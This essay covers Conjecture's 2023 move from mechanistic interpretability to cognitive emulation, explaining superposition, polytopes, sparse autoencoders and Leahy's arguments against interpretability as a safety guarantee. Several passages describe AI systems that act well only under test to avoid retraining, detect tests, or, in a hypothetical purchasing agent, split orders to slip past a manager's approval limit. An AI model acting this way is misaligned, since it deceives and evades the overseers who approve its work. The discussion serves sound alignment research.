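# Conjecture's 2023 move from interpretability research to cognitive emulation

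## Conjecture and the terms of the debate

Conjecture is a London company that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems, including ones that may come to surpass people, to do what people want. During its first year, its researchers put much of their effort into mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of a trained neural network to work out how it produces its results. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), posted on 25 February, introduced a new primary agenda of building AI from steps that people can follow, modelled on human reasoning, with as little reliance as possible on computation that nobody understands. The change bears on whether people can learn to understand large trained networks well enough to trust them or should build something else, a question that divides alignment researchers.

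### The company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, an open-source community that built the language models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, each was the largest open-source release at the time. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) lists three founders and five early employees at the start, while Leahy (2024) recalled a group of seven in *2 Years*.

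The founders publicly announced Conjecture on 8 April 2022. Their aim was to "scale alignment research" (Conjecture, 2022). They set it up as a for-profit company that would sell products, because they thought this would attract investment quickly and still leave them free to expand the research. Early backers included the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

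Conjecture's founders thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive soon. They broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that networks keep gaining abilities as developers enlarge them and give them more data and computing power. They also thought the first AGI would probably come from existing machine-learning methods, so Conjecture began from the position that somebody would have to make trained networks safe.

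Conjecture's launch post listed three research directions: interpretability, a theory of language models as simulators of many kinds of text, and a study of the history and philosophy of alignment research. The possible interpretability projects included finding and editing the facts that a language model stores, training one language model to label another's neurons, and studying how models learn a new task from examples in their prompt. The company wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and it put less weight on the painstaking tracing of small circuits that other groups pursued.

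Interpretability made up much of Conjecture's output. The company's list of its own posts includes at least eight on the internals of neural networks, or on the work of interpreting them, between July 2022 and February 2023. The last went up four days before Conjecture announced cognitive emulation.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A developer who trains a neural network chooses a measure of error and an arrangement of simple units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from other units according to adjustable weights. An automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, so the developer doesn't write out the steps as a programmer of ordinary software would. In end-to-end training, one network learns the whole task this way, from raw input to final answer, and nobody specifies the intermediate steps.

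Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, describe a neural network as a program that people have "grown" more than written. They compare it with the human genome. A laboratory can sequence all of a patient's genes and recognise a few mutations with known effects, but no one can interpret most of the sequence. Similarly, a network's owner can print out every weight, but no one can explain what the weights do together, which makes the network opaque. Conjecture calls computation that works without anyone knowing how "Magic", and it counts a lot of human intuition as Magic too.

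A small example comes from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, in the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*. Nanda had trained a small network to do addition on a clock face, where the count starts again after the last hour. On a twelve-hour clock 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers, get 14 and take away 12. Nanda gave the network no method at all, only a score for the accuracy of its predictions, and it settled on trigonometry. Roughly, the method treats each number as an angle. On the twelve-hour clock 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees; together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is where the 2 stands. To combine the angles the network relied on identities of the kind found in school textbooks:

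cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

Nobody had asked for this procedure, and nobody could have detected it from the answers, because the ordinary method would have given the same ones. Nanda found it by studying the weights. The example shows that training can produce a procedure its designer never had in mind, but that a patient researcher can sometimes recover it. Nanda claimed only that such understanding is possible "in some contexts", and this context was favorable because the network was tiny and the task had an exact mathematical description against which to check a guess. No such description exists for holding a conversation or running a company's accounts.

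### What good behaviour leaves open

If the answers are right, it may seem not to matter how the network reached them. The reply from alignment researchers turns on what they call inner alignment: the problem of getting a trained network to pursue the goal that its developers trained it on, and not some other goal that happened to fit the training data equally well. ("Pursue" need not imply wishes or feelings here. It means that the system's behaviour keeps steering towards some result when circumstances change.)

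Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit in every training maze is a green door. Heading for the exit and heading for green things earn the same reward, so training, which depends only on the reward, does not favor either behavior. Testing the program on a thousand new mazes would not show which behavior it had learned if the doors were still green. The difference would show only in a maze with a red door and a green plant in the corner.

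Testing with red doors is good practice, but it works only if someone has thought of door colour beforehand, and for a system trained on a large share of the world's text, there is no clear limit to the things that happened to go together in training. Testing is harder still if the system is capable enough to tell a test from real use. Whatever its goal, such a system could have a reason to behave well in the test if behaving badly would lead its developers to retrain it. Well-aligned and badly aligned systems would then both be expected to produce good results, so those results would be poor evidence of which kind a system was. Conjecture named both inner alignment and deception among the problems it meant to work on.

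Leahy and Alfour add a complaint from software engineering. An engineer can test each function of a program by itself. The standard evaluations of AI models test only the whole model, because nobody knows what its pieces are, and a change that fixes one result often spoils another without warning. They conclude that evaluations are not really tests at all. This seems to me a stronger claim than they need, since behavioural tests do catch failures, and developers learn something useful from those failures.

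 What such tests cannot do is decide between two goals that agree on every case the testers tried.

### Reading the internals

Interpretability looked like a remedy because two goals that produce the same behaviour may still rest on different computations. If the maze program has an internal signal that tracks greenness and steers its moves, a researcher who finds that signal can identify the problem before the program encounters a red door. Nanda gives much the same motive in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, saying that people do not know how to understand a model's cognition and so cannot answer the questions about it that matter most for safety. In 2022, Conjecture hoped that interpretability research would supply tools for implementing alignment proposals and make conceptual problems concrete.

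AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is sceptical of mechanistic interpretability but defines it fairly as reverse-engineering, in which researchers look for the neurons and circuits (groups of connected neurons) that carry out a given task. Reverse-engineering requires identifying a network's parts, but single neurons, the natural first guess, often don't correspond to single features of the input. One neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Because of this property, called polysemanticity, a researcher who sees the neuron active cannot tell from that alone what the network has detected.

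A leading explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across several neurons and letting the directions overlap. Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Think of their two activity levels as a point on a sheet of paper, and give three features, A, B and C, three arrows of length 1 at equal angles:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
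- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's reading is how far the current point lies along that feature's arrow, and a reading below zero counts as absent. When A occurs alone, A reads 1 and the others read −0.5, so only A counts as present. When A and B occur together, their arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each reads only half its proper strength. When all three features occur together, the arrows cancel and nothing registers. The scheme is worthwhile as long as features seldom occur together, which is true of most things that a text or a picture might contain. But the first neuron shifts with all three features, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

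Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, and researchers start without a list of the arrows. Chris Olah, whose team at Anthropic works on these questions, said in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the value of the research for safety increasingly seemed to him to depend on superposition. Conjecture's interpretability team also worked on superposition.

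### The dates, and a gap in the record

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | Conjecture announces its launch, with interpretability as one of three research directions |
| 23 November 2022 | Conjecture publishes a critical review of its own first eight months |
| 25 February 2023 | Conjecture announces cognitive emulation as its primary agenda |
| March 2023 | Leahy gives a talk at MIT on obstacles to interpretability's usefulness for AGI safety |
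| 29 August 2023 | Leahy publishes a short summary of the talk, with slides and video |

Conjecture did not explain in its February 2023 announcement why it had moved away from interpretability, or even say that it had. It also withheld most technical details because, it said, other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. One commenter on the post guessed that the new agenda would consist largely of applying mechanistic interpretability to language models so that less and less Magic remained.

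The reasons therefore have to come from several documents, none of which fully explains the move. In its November 2022 self-review, Conjecture gave a low estimate of what its interpretability work had achieved in practice, but at the time it was drafting an agenda that still included mechanistic interpretability. It also wrote that, with limited funding, it preferred one unifying agenda to a spread of bets. Limited funding was a reason to drop some work, but it doesn't explain why Conjecture dropped interpretability in particular.

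In *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, Leahy (2023), Conjecture's chief executive, argued that interpretability might not make advanced AI safe. The post is based on a talk he gave within weeks of the announcement that Conjecture was changing its agenda. It is good evidence of what he believed at the time, but weaker evidence of why the company changed its agenda, because it does not mention the change.

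The company's later statements fill little of the gap. The closest is the anniversary post of February 2024, in which Leahy lists interpretability among the approaches Conjecture had tried and then mentions "many months of dead ends", without explaining which approach had failed or how. He dates the first ideas for cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022, before the self-review and around the time the company was finishing its first large interpretability paper. If that is right, the new agenda began while Conjecture was still working on the old one, and the self-review cannot have prompted it. The date may be unreliable, however, because Leahy was recalling it well over a year later, in a post that also invites business customers.

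The December 2024 roadmap describes the dangers of building on networks that nobody understands. That explains why Conjecture wanted an alternative, but someone with the same worry could instead conclude that interpretability deserved more effort.

Interpretability work continued after the announcement. Conjecture's list includes a post of 16 May 2023 on a method for discovering what the components of a network do. Lee Sharkey, who had written about interpretability for Conjecture in 2022, continued to work on it elsewhere. By January 2025 he was at Apollo Research and the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and MIT.

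## What Conjecture's interpretability research found

Conjecture's first large interpretability paper, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), looked for a better unit than the neuron for describing what a network computes. It began with polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

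Other researchers had proposed directions across several neurons as a better unit than single neurons. Black and colleagues thought that directions were incomplete too, because a network can treat the same direction differently at different strengths. When they scaled up all the internal activity InceptionV1 produced for a photograph of a cougar by the same factor, the direction stayed the same, but the network classified the photograph as a cheetah.

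### Regions with flat sides

The cause is a step that most networks apply after computing each neuron's weighted sum. In its simplest form, called ReLU, the neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. So each neuron is either on or off. The boundary between the two states is a straight line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and the equivalent flat surface if it has more.

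A network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let the neurons compute

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, y)
- h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1)

and let the output be h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃. The three boundaries are the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. The first line cuts the plane in two. The second crosses the first and makes four pieces. The third crosses both of the others at different points, so it passes through three pieces and splits each of them, which makes seven. Three on-off switches have eight possible settings, but one of them never occurs: x and y cannot both be negative while their sum is above 1. In each of the seven regions the network reduces to a single formula.

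| Neurons on (1) or off (0) | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | x < 0, y < 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | x > 0, y < 0, x + y < 1 | x |
| 0 1 0 | x < 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | y |
| 1 1 0 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | x + y |
| 1 0 1 | x > 0, y < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − 2y |
| 0 1 1 | x < 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − 2x − y |
| 1 1 1 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y |

Each formula is an affine map, meaning that it multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers and adds a constant. The table also shows a small example of the cougar problem. The input (0.25, 0.25) gives an output of 0.5. Tripling the input to (0.75, 0.75) still gives 0.5, and multiplying the original input by six, to (1.5, 1.5), gives −1. All three inputs lie in the same direction, but the last two are across a boundary from the first.

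The same holds for larger networks. If D is a grid of numbers with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off, a network with one hidden layer computes

output = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x now stands for the whole list of inputs, and the W's and b's are the weights and constants fixed in training. While D stays the same, the whole expression is one affine map. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) contains a proof that the inputs sharing one on-off pattern always form a convex polytope, which is a region with flat sides and no dents. Each neuron's state amounts to a linear inequality on the inputs, and a list of linear inequalities marks out exactly such a shape. Later layers fit the same argument, because once the earlier neurons' states are fixed, a later neuron's sum is also an affine function of the input.

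Black and colleagues wanted to use this geometry, which they did not claim as their own, for interpretation, but the number of regions was an obstacle. N neurons allow up to 2^N on-off patterns, so three hundred neurons allow about 10^90. Real networks produce fewer regions than that, but the number still grows exponentially. The researchers therefore worked with the patterns, which they called spline codes, and grouped similar ones together.

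Grouping codes makes sense if the network treats inputs in neighbouring regions in much the same way. Regions that share a boundary differ in the state of only one neuron. In the small network above, switching on the third neuron changes x + y to 2 − x − y, which reverses the slope. But in a network with thousands of neurons, one switch should usually change the map only slightly, provided no neuron has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues made that assumption and proposed that a feature is a group of nearby regions with similar maps.

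### What the polytope experiments showed

The proposal led to three predictions. The first was that a direction with several meanings would pass through several regions with one meaning each, which the researchers called monosemantic. They ran a standard clustering algorithm on activations (the numbers that neurons output for a given input) from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. Most clusters had a single recognisable theme, such as one kind of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked, although a code records only which neurons are on, not how strongly. In GPT-2's early layers, one cluster contained both "http" and "https", and in later layers another contained different words for groups of patients in medical trials.

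These clusters are weaker support for polytopes than they may appear. Black and colleagues explained that networks compute roughly smooth functions, so any small enough neighbourhood of activations should have one meaning. The same clusters would therefore be expected without the polytope view. They also ran a comparison that could have favoured their view over the older one. Using a standard method for splitting data into additive parts, they extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 Small and checked whether each direction ran through clusters with different meanings. Most directions had only one meaning, and the same procedure found such directions in InceptionV1. On this evidence, well-chosen directions explain much of what polytopes were meant to explain.

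The second prediction was that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, the researchers counted the neurons whose state differed between two images and divided by the distance between the two sets of activations. The prediction held in the trained network but not in an untrained one, and the gap widened in layers closer to the output. A statistical test put the probability of so large a gap arising by chance at about 4 in 10^46. This is strong evidence that the gap exists, but the gap was small, and the researchers pointed out that the axis of their chart began at 80 per cent.

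The third prediction was that if boundaries mark the limits within which a direction keeps its meaning, scaling the activations for the cougar should change the network's answer where boundaries are dense. Black and colleagues found a dense shell of boundaries about halfway between the original activations and zero. When they scaled the activations up, they passed through fewer and fewer boundaries, but the network's answer still changed many times. They concluded that the boundaries marked only the inner limit of a direction's valid range, and that the evidence only partly supported the prediction.

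The researchers had given up directions that mean the same thing everywhere, which are convenient, for directions that hold only locally. They asked whether this trade was worthwhile and answered, "we're not sure". Clustering also assigns each activation to one group, but a sentence may be about a patient, in the past tense and in French at once. A useful description would list those properties separately, which polytopes did not yet allow. The researchers also did not know how to extend the approach to attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, because activations multiply one another there.

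### Recovering features with sparse autoencoders

Conjecture's next approach returned to treating features as directions and addressed superposition directly. In mid-December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* a simple way to find more features than a layer has neurons. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023) presents the task as a game. One player secretly chooses some feature directions and gives the other a set of points, each a mixture of a few of those directions. The other player has to work out the directions from the points alone.

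The autoencoder is a small network that plays the second part. It receives a list x of h activations and computes a list c of J coefficients, one for each entry in a dictionary of directions. A ReLU step keeps every coefficient at zero or above. The network then multiplies each dictionary entry by its coefficient and adds up the results to rebuild x. If D now stands for the dictionary, training minimises

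L = (1/h)‖x − Dc‖² + (α/J)Σ|cⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, weighted by α. Every dictionary entry must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the entries longer and the coefficients smaller.

A two-dimensional example shows why the penalty matters. The three arrows used above to explain superposition were A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). If each data point contains one of these features at full strength, a dictionary with entries pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every point perfectly. For instance, it makes B from 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up". Reconstruction error alone therefore cannot distinguish this dictionary from one containing the true features. But the coefficients for B add up to 1.37, while a dictionary that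 contains B itself needs a single coefficient of 1. No dictionary can achieve a total below 1, because steps with a total length below 1 cannot reach a point at distance 1. The penalty is therefore lowest when the dictionary contains exactly A, B and C.

It also determines which coefficients describe a mixture. The point A + B can be written with coefficients (1, 1, 0). Since the three arrows sum to zero, (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) gives the same point, but training favours the first set because its coefficients sum to 2 rather than 3.5. The method can recover the true features only if they occur separately often enough. If A and B always occurred together, one entry pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would describe them with a coefficient of 1, and the autoencoder would learn the pair as a single feature.

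Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, twice as many as there were dimensions. Each data point combined about five features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. To score a learned dictionary, they found the entry closest in angle to each true feature and averaged the similarities, so a score of 1 meant perfect recovery.

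The method recovered the true features almost completely as long as α was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3, which slightly surprised the researchers. It still worked well with a dictionary up to eight times larger than necessary, which was useful because nobody knows in advance how many features a real network has. The researchers also looked for signs of success that did not depend on knowing the true features. The most intuitive was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Since a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, two that agree have probably both found the real features.

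The results on a real language model were much less clear. The model was small, with six layers and 31 million parameters, and the researchers had trained it on Wikipedia. Similarity between dictionaries of different sizes never rose above about 0.4. On the artificial data, an oversized dictionary had contained unused entries, but with the language model, even a dictionary of 102,400 entries had none. This could mean that the model stored more than 100,000 features, or over 400 for each of the 256 dimensions of the main channel between its layers. The researchers stressed that they had little confidence in this number, but wrote that if it was roughly right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them.

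They also considered what to do if the method proved too expensive. Building models without superposition, or with features that were easier to extract, looked "increasingly attractive to us". Anthropic's researchers had raised the same option. It is still very different from cognitive emulation, because people would have to interpret the network after it was trained. Yet ten weeks before Conjecture announced its new agenda, its interpretability researchers were already considering changing how AI is built and not only how people study it.

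In a later comment on *Taking features out of superposition*, Sharkey wrote that he regretted giving a specific number for the pessimistic estimate, because many people had read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the researchers had not trained the language-model autoencoders for long enough. He also acknowledged a mistake in the loss, which he recalled Logan Smith spotting during a later project. The researchers had divided the penalty by the number of dictionary entries, which weakened it as the dictionary grew and made the right settings harder to find. He added that the penalty itself tends to make the coefficients too small. A reader gave an example in which the right answer is 2 and the loss is (g − 2)² + g, so the guess g that minimizes the loss is 1.5.

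A follow-up had meanwhile given more encouraging results. *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*, posted on 30 April 2023, covers a far smaller model, with only 64 neurons in the layer studied. The measurements looked much more like those from the artificial data. The researchers tentatively estimated that the layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, of which about 600 were easy to label. One was active for the full stop after "Mr". In their slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge dated most of the work to January and February 2023, so it overlapped with the final weeks before the change of agenda.

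Others soon checked and extended the method. *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) describes a successful replication of the experiments on artificial data and mentions two more, one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Sharkey later supervised the project that became *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). He estimated that the December report had probably moved this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months.

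### Reading the weights directly

Another Conjecture project used the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix (a grid of numbers, such as the weights of a layer) into simple parts. It needed neither data nor a second network. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Both directions combine the two coordinates, so someone who looked at one coordinate at a time would miss the pattern.

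Conjecture's researchers applied this decomposition to the weights of GPT-2 models. A language model's last step converts its internal activity into a score for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The researchers applied the same conversion to the directions from the decomposition and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers of GPT-2 Medium, they judged 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions to be highly interpretable. One attention head, a unit of the attention mechanism, had directions with tokens about reading, writing and social media. When the researchers asked GPT-3 to label the directions, it often gave reasonable names, which suggested that people would not have to inspect each one by hand.

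Conjecture's researchers could also edit the model by removing one direction from its weights. This lowered the scores of tokens related to that direction's theme and had comparatively little effect on others. Changing the model's final output was harder, apparently because many layers did similar work and could compensate for the removal.

The decomposition cannot return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so the limit for an attention head in these models is 64. If networks store many more features than they have dimensions, the method will miss most of them. It also treats the network as a series of linear steps, the assumption that the polytope paper had set out to correct. When a reader asked how the two fitted together, the researchers answered that they did not, and that the team was trying several perspectives without committing to any. Researchers have continued to work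 on the idea. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate different computations within one attention head, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes the decomposition as an alternative to sparse autoencoders that needs less computation.

### The company's verdict

On 23 November 2022, before the autoencoder report appeared, Conjecture published a review of its first eight months, in which it wrote that most of its efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". It said its interpretability research had not produced new methods that made networks easier to interpret. The company was similarly critical of its theory of language models as simulators, its work on the philosophy of alignment research, a training programme for independent researchers and its attempts to slow the race between AI developers.

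In the review, Conjecture judged interpretability by "affordances", meaning concrete things that researchers can do after a result and could not do before. A method for finding and removing the maze program's signal for greenness would be an affordance, but a new account of how networks represent colour would not count until somebody could use it. Conjecture called the current practical utility of polytopes "negligible". It allowed that the work might bring future affordances closer, but saw no clear way to use polytopes to interpret a network better. It similarly criticised another of its posts, on how a capable AI might evade interpretability tools, for dealing with conceptual rather than technical problems.

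The polytope paper supports that verdict. Its method could sort activations into clusters, but other methods could already do that, and the directions extracted for comparison were about as meaningful as the clusters. However, the test is harder on early research than on late research. Working out that neurons are the wrong unit may be necessary before anyone can build a useful tool, but the test gives no credit for it at the time. The other two projects would have done better. People can use one to remove a theme from a model's weights, even if the effect on the output is weak. The other, the autoencoder, gave researchers a procedure they could run on any network, although at the time it had clearly worked only on artificial data.

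In November 2022, Conjecture thought that its interpretability research had achieved little so far but was getting better. It had replaced long projects with short research cycles, and said that the interpretability team had "learned more in the last 2 months than the first 6". It was preparing several results for publication. It blamed part of the earlier slowness on excessive polishing, some of it intended to impress funders, and said it could have released the polytope work sooner. It was also drafting an agenda that would combine mechanistic interpretability with the study of language models, the philosophy of alignment research and the building of research tools.

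Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted the same retrospective on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. Neel Nanda, one of several people who replied, broadly agreed that Conjecture had done nothing that reached the hard core of alignment. He saw a mixture of fixable mistakes and deeper problems, but did not suggest that the company should leave the field. He strongly supported its plan to publish quickly, because he thought mechanistic interpretability was full of easy opportunities and that he could probably find something worth a rough blog post in a day.

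Ben Pace, who helps run the forum, welcomed the distinction between releasing work that the company liked and making progress on alignment. He found the team more competent and focused than he had expected, at about the 88th percentile of the outcomes he had imagined. He objected mainly to the company's plan to sell products and to what he considered a less than frank style of cooperation with other groups. Neither he nor Nanda took the review as evidence that interpretability had failed.

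### Whether eight months was a fair trial

In a third reply, Alex Flint described alignment research as "a long slow slog" in which real progress seemed to have come from long periods of staring at the problem, and asked how Conjecture chose what to study in its two-week sprints. Eight months looks short by that standard, and the team had spent part of that time hiring, raising money and building the computing systems for its research.

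Conjecture's answer to this followed from its views on timing. In its review, Conjecture argued that alignment researchers had to advance much faster than traditional science because advanced AI might arrive soon. If only a few years are left, a field that needs twenty years to produce results will not help, however sound its methods are. Conjecture could therefore reasonably ask whether its interpretability work would deliver in time, and after eight months of research on polytopes, the work was not on course to do so. Someone who expected AGI to be decades away could have looked at the same results and decided to continue.

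The short timetable still doesn't explain why the company would judge interpretability by its polytope work. The sparse autoencoder report came out about three weeks after the review, and it was the work that other researchers went on to use. It also came from the new way of working, in which researchers released rough results quickly and asked others to build on them. Sharkey later argued that the benefits of such a policy can take a long time to show. Anyone assessing the programme in November 2022 would have missed its most useful result, which came out in December with an alarming estimate of the resources it would require. The lead researcher came to regret that estimate.

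The public record doesn't show how much weight Conjecture's leaders gave the result or the estimate. In the April update, the researchers wrote that they had not had much time for the project since December. By June 2023, the replication team described Sharkey, Braun and Millidge as formerly at Conjecture. The team had rewritten the code from scratch because the original still belonged to the company.

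## Why Leahy thought interpretability would not make advanced AI safe

In its self-review, Conjecture assessed what its interpretability research had achieved so far. In his MIT talk the following March, Leahy was more pessimistic about what the whole field could do for the safety of AGI. He saw two main barriers, one technical and one political, and thought that by default the research would probably do more harm than good. His written summary, *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety*, states each argument in a few sentences, so the premises need some explanation.

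### The weights are only part of the system

The technical argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced system will keep learning while in use, act on its surroundings and store much of its thinking there.
2. Its behaviour will therefore depend on its surroundings as well as its weights.
3. Mechanistic interpretability explains the computations inside the network.
4. So even a complete explanation of the network will not tell anyone what the system will do, unless they also have a model of its surroundings.
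5. The system will also reason about its own thinking, so they will need a model of learning and cognition too.

A company might use an AI system to buy its supplies. The system's weights never change, and it keeps its plan in a text file. At each step it reads the file and any new messages, takes one action and rewrites the file. In one office, the plan is to get three quotes, take the cheapest and ask the manager about anything over £500. In another office, after weeks of refused requests, the system has added a line about splitting large orders so that none goes over £500. A researcher who had explained every weight would explain both systems the same way, even though only one is evading its manager.

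If s is the content of the file, o is what the system observes and a is its action, each step has the form

(a, new s) = f(s, o)

If interpretability succeeded completely, it would give the researcher f, the function the system computes. To know what the system will do next month, the researcher would also need its present state s and some way to predict every future input o, which depends on the suppliers, the manager and the system's own earlier actions. If the system also learns by changing its weights, f will change too, and the researcher would need to know how experience changes it.

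The last premise makes the system's thinking even harder to predict. Suppose the system notices that it often misjudges delivery times and writes itself a new procedure for estimating them. Its later thinking then depends on its judgement of its earlier thinking. To foresee the change, a researcher would have to know how the system evaluates its own methods and which alternatives it would think of, and no one has a theory of cognition that can predict these things even for people.

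An overseer could open the file and read a page of English far more easily than a billion weights. That would be enough in the second office, but a note's meaning depends on the network that reads it. "Handle large orders in the usual way" looks harmless, yet it could preserve the same practice. The overseer would have to study the file and the network together. Leahy recommended something close to this when he replied to a reader that studying "just the model" would not be good enough in the long term.

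### Whether the thinking would stay inside

Another reader disputed the first premise, expecting moving data in and out of the model to be too slow for an AGI to store much of its thinking elsewhere. The reader thought an AGI would do better to modify itself and become more intelligent. Leahy strongly disagreed, arguing that "AGI isn't magic", but he said he might be wrong and called the question a crux, meaning a point on which the whole disagreement depends.

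On this point, developments so far have supported Leahy. Developers now routinely give models files, search engines and other software, and in the multi-agent incidents of 2026 the agents coordinated through shared messages. The commenter's alternative would not have helped interpretability anyway, because an explanation of a system's weights goes out of date even sooner if the system rewrites itself than if it keeps notes.

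A better objection is that safety may not require a full prediction. It came up in November 2022 in the discussion of *The limited upside of interpretability*, a post with an argument close to Leahy's. The post uses an idea from ecology called computational irreducibility, which is that for some systems, no shortcut gives the future state faster than letting the system run. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating the time in between, but ecologists who can predict the rough mix of species in a forest often can't predict which tree will fill a particular gap. If an AGI and its environment behave like the forest, the surest way to learn what the AGI will do in that environment is to run it there, which a cautious developer wants to avoid.

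In reply, a reader pointed to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. The reader suggested that such coarse predictions might be enough for safety. For example, researchers might find that a network computes whether it is still in a training environment, change that result, and see the network start trying to cheat people. The reader thought this scenario was unrealistically optimistic, but that the post's argument did not rule it out. The post's author agreed that detailed predictions were out of reach and was less pessimistic about coarse ones, though still not hopeful.

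The AlphaZero reply also weakens part of Leahy's argument. The people overseeing the purchasing system need to know whether the network treats the £500 limit as a rule or as an obstacle, and its activations might reveal that. They don't need a forecast of next month's orders. If the system keeps learning, they would have to check it repeatedly, and a sufficiently capable system might defeat their tools. The technical argument is therefore strong against the hope of certifying a network once and then trusting it, but weaker against regular inspection with imperfect tools, which is closer to what some interpretability researchers now hope for. Neel Nanda, for example, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully, but by the time Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among many.

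### Who would use the results

Leahy's political argument is that most interpretability research will make AI systems more capable without bringing them under oversight. This is consistent with the technical argument that the research explains too little to make a system safe, because improving a system takes less knowledge than showing that it is safe. An engineer with a rough idea of why a model fails can try a change and keep it if the scores go up, but showing that the model is safe requires ruling out unexpected behavior.

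Leahy also wrote that institutions are not set up to resist using capability gains or to submit to monitoring and control, and have no incentive to do so. Suppose a tool shows a company why its model makes mistakes in long calculations, and also that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Fixing the calculations would improve the product within weeks. Acting on the second finding could delay a release, and if the company did nothing, outsiders might never learn of the finding.

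*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways in which interpretability research could raise capabilities. It could produce an improvement directly, suggest an idea that others turn into one, or help engineers find faults faster. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, and of only two recent papers on new capabilities with interpretability research as a core motivation. They did not find this very reassuring, because better tools would probably be more useful for both safety and capabilities, and the lack of capability gains might only mean that the tools were still poor.

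One researcher they consulted thought that alignment would require understanding models well enough to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training, and expected such understanding to bring a high risk of massive capability gains. Nanda, whom they also consulted, agreed that successful interpretability would help both alignment and capabilities. He still thought interpretability research was far better on balance than most capabilities work, and he opposed secrecy because he wanted a large, open field.

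### The test case of Hungry Hungry Hippos

The worry had been mostly theoretical until a concrete example came up on the alignment forums. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* pointed out that Fu, Dao and colleagues had designed H3, a new kind of layer for language models, with some help from interpretability research (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022).

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A state space model instead carries a running summary, x, and updates it with each new input, u:

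xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

Here A and B are grids of numbers, which most models learn in training. The amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but such models had been worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues used two small artificial tasks. In the associative recall task, a model sees a sequence such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2, because 2 followed the earlier "a". In the induction head task, it has to give whatever followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had argued from their interpretability research that the ability to solve tasks like these accounts for most of a transformer's skill at learning from its prompt.

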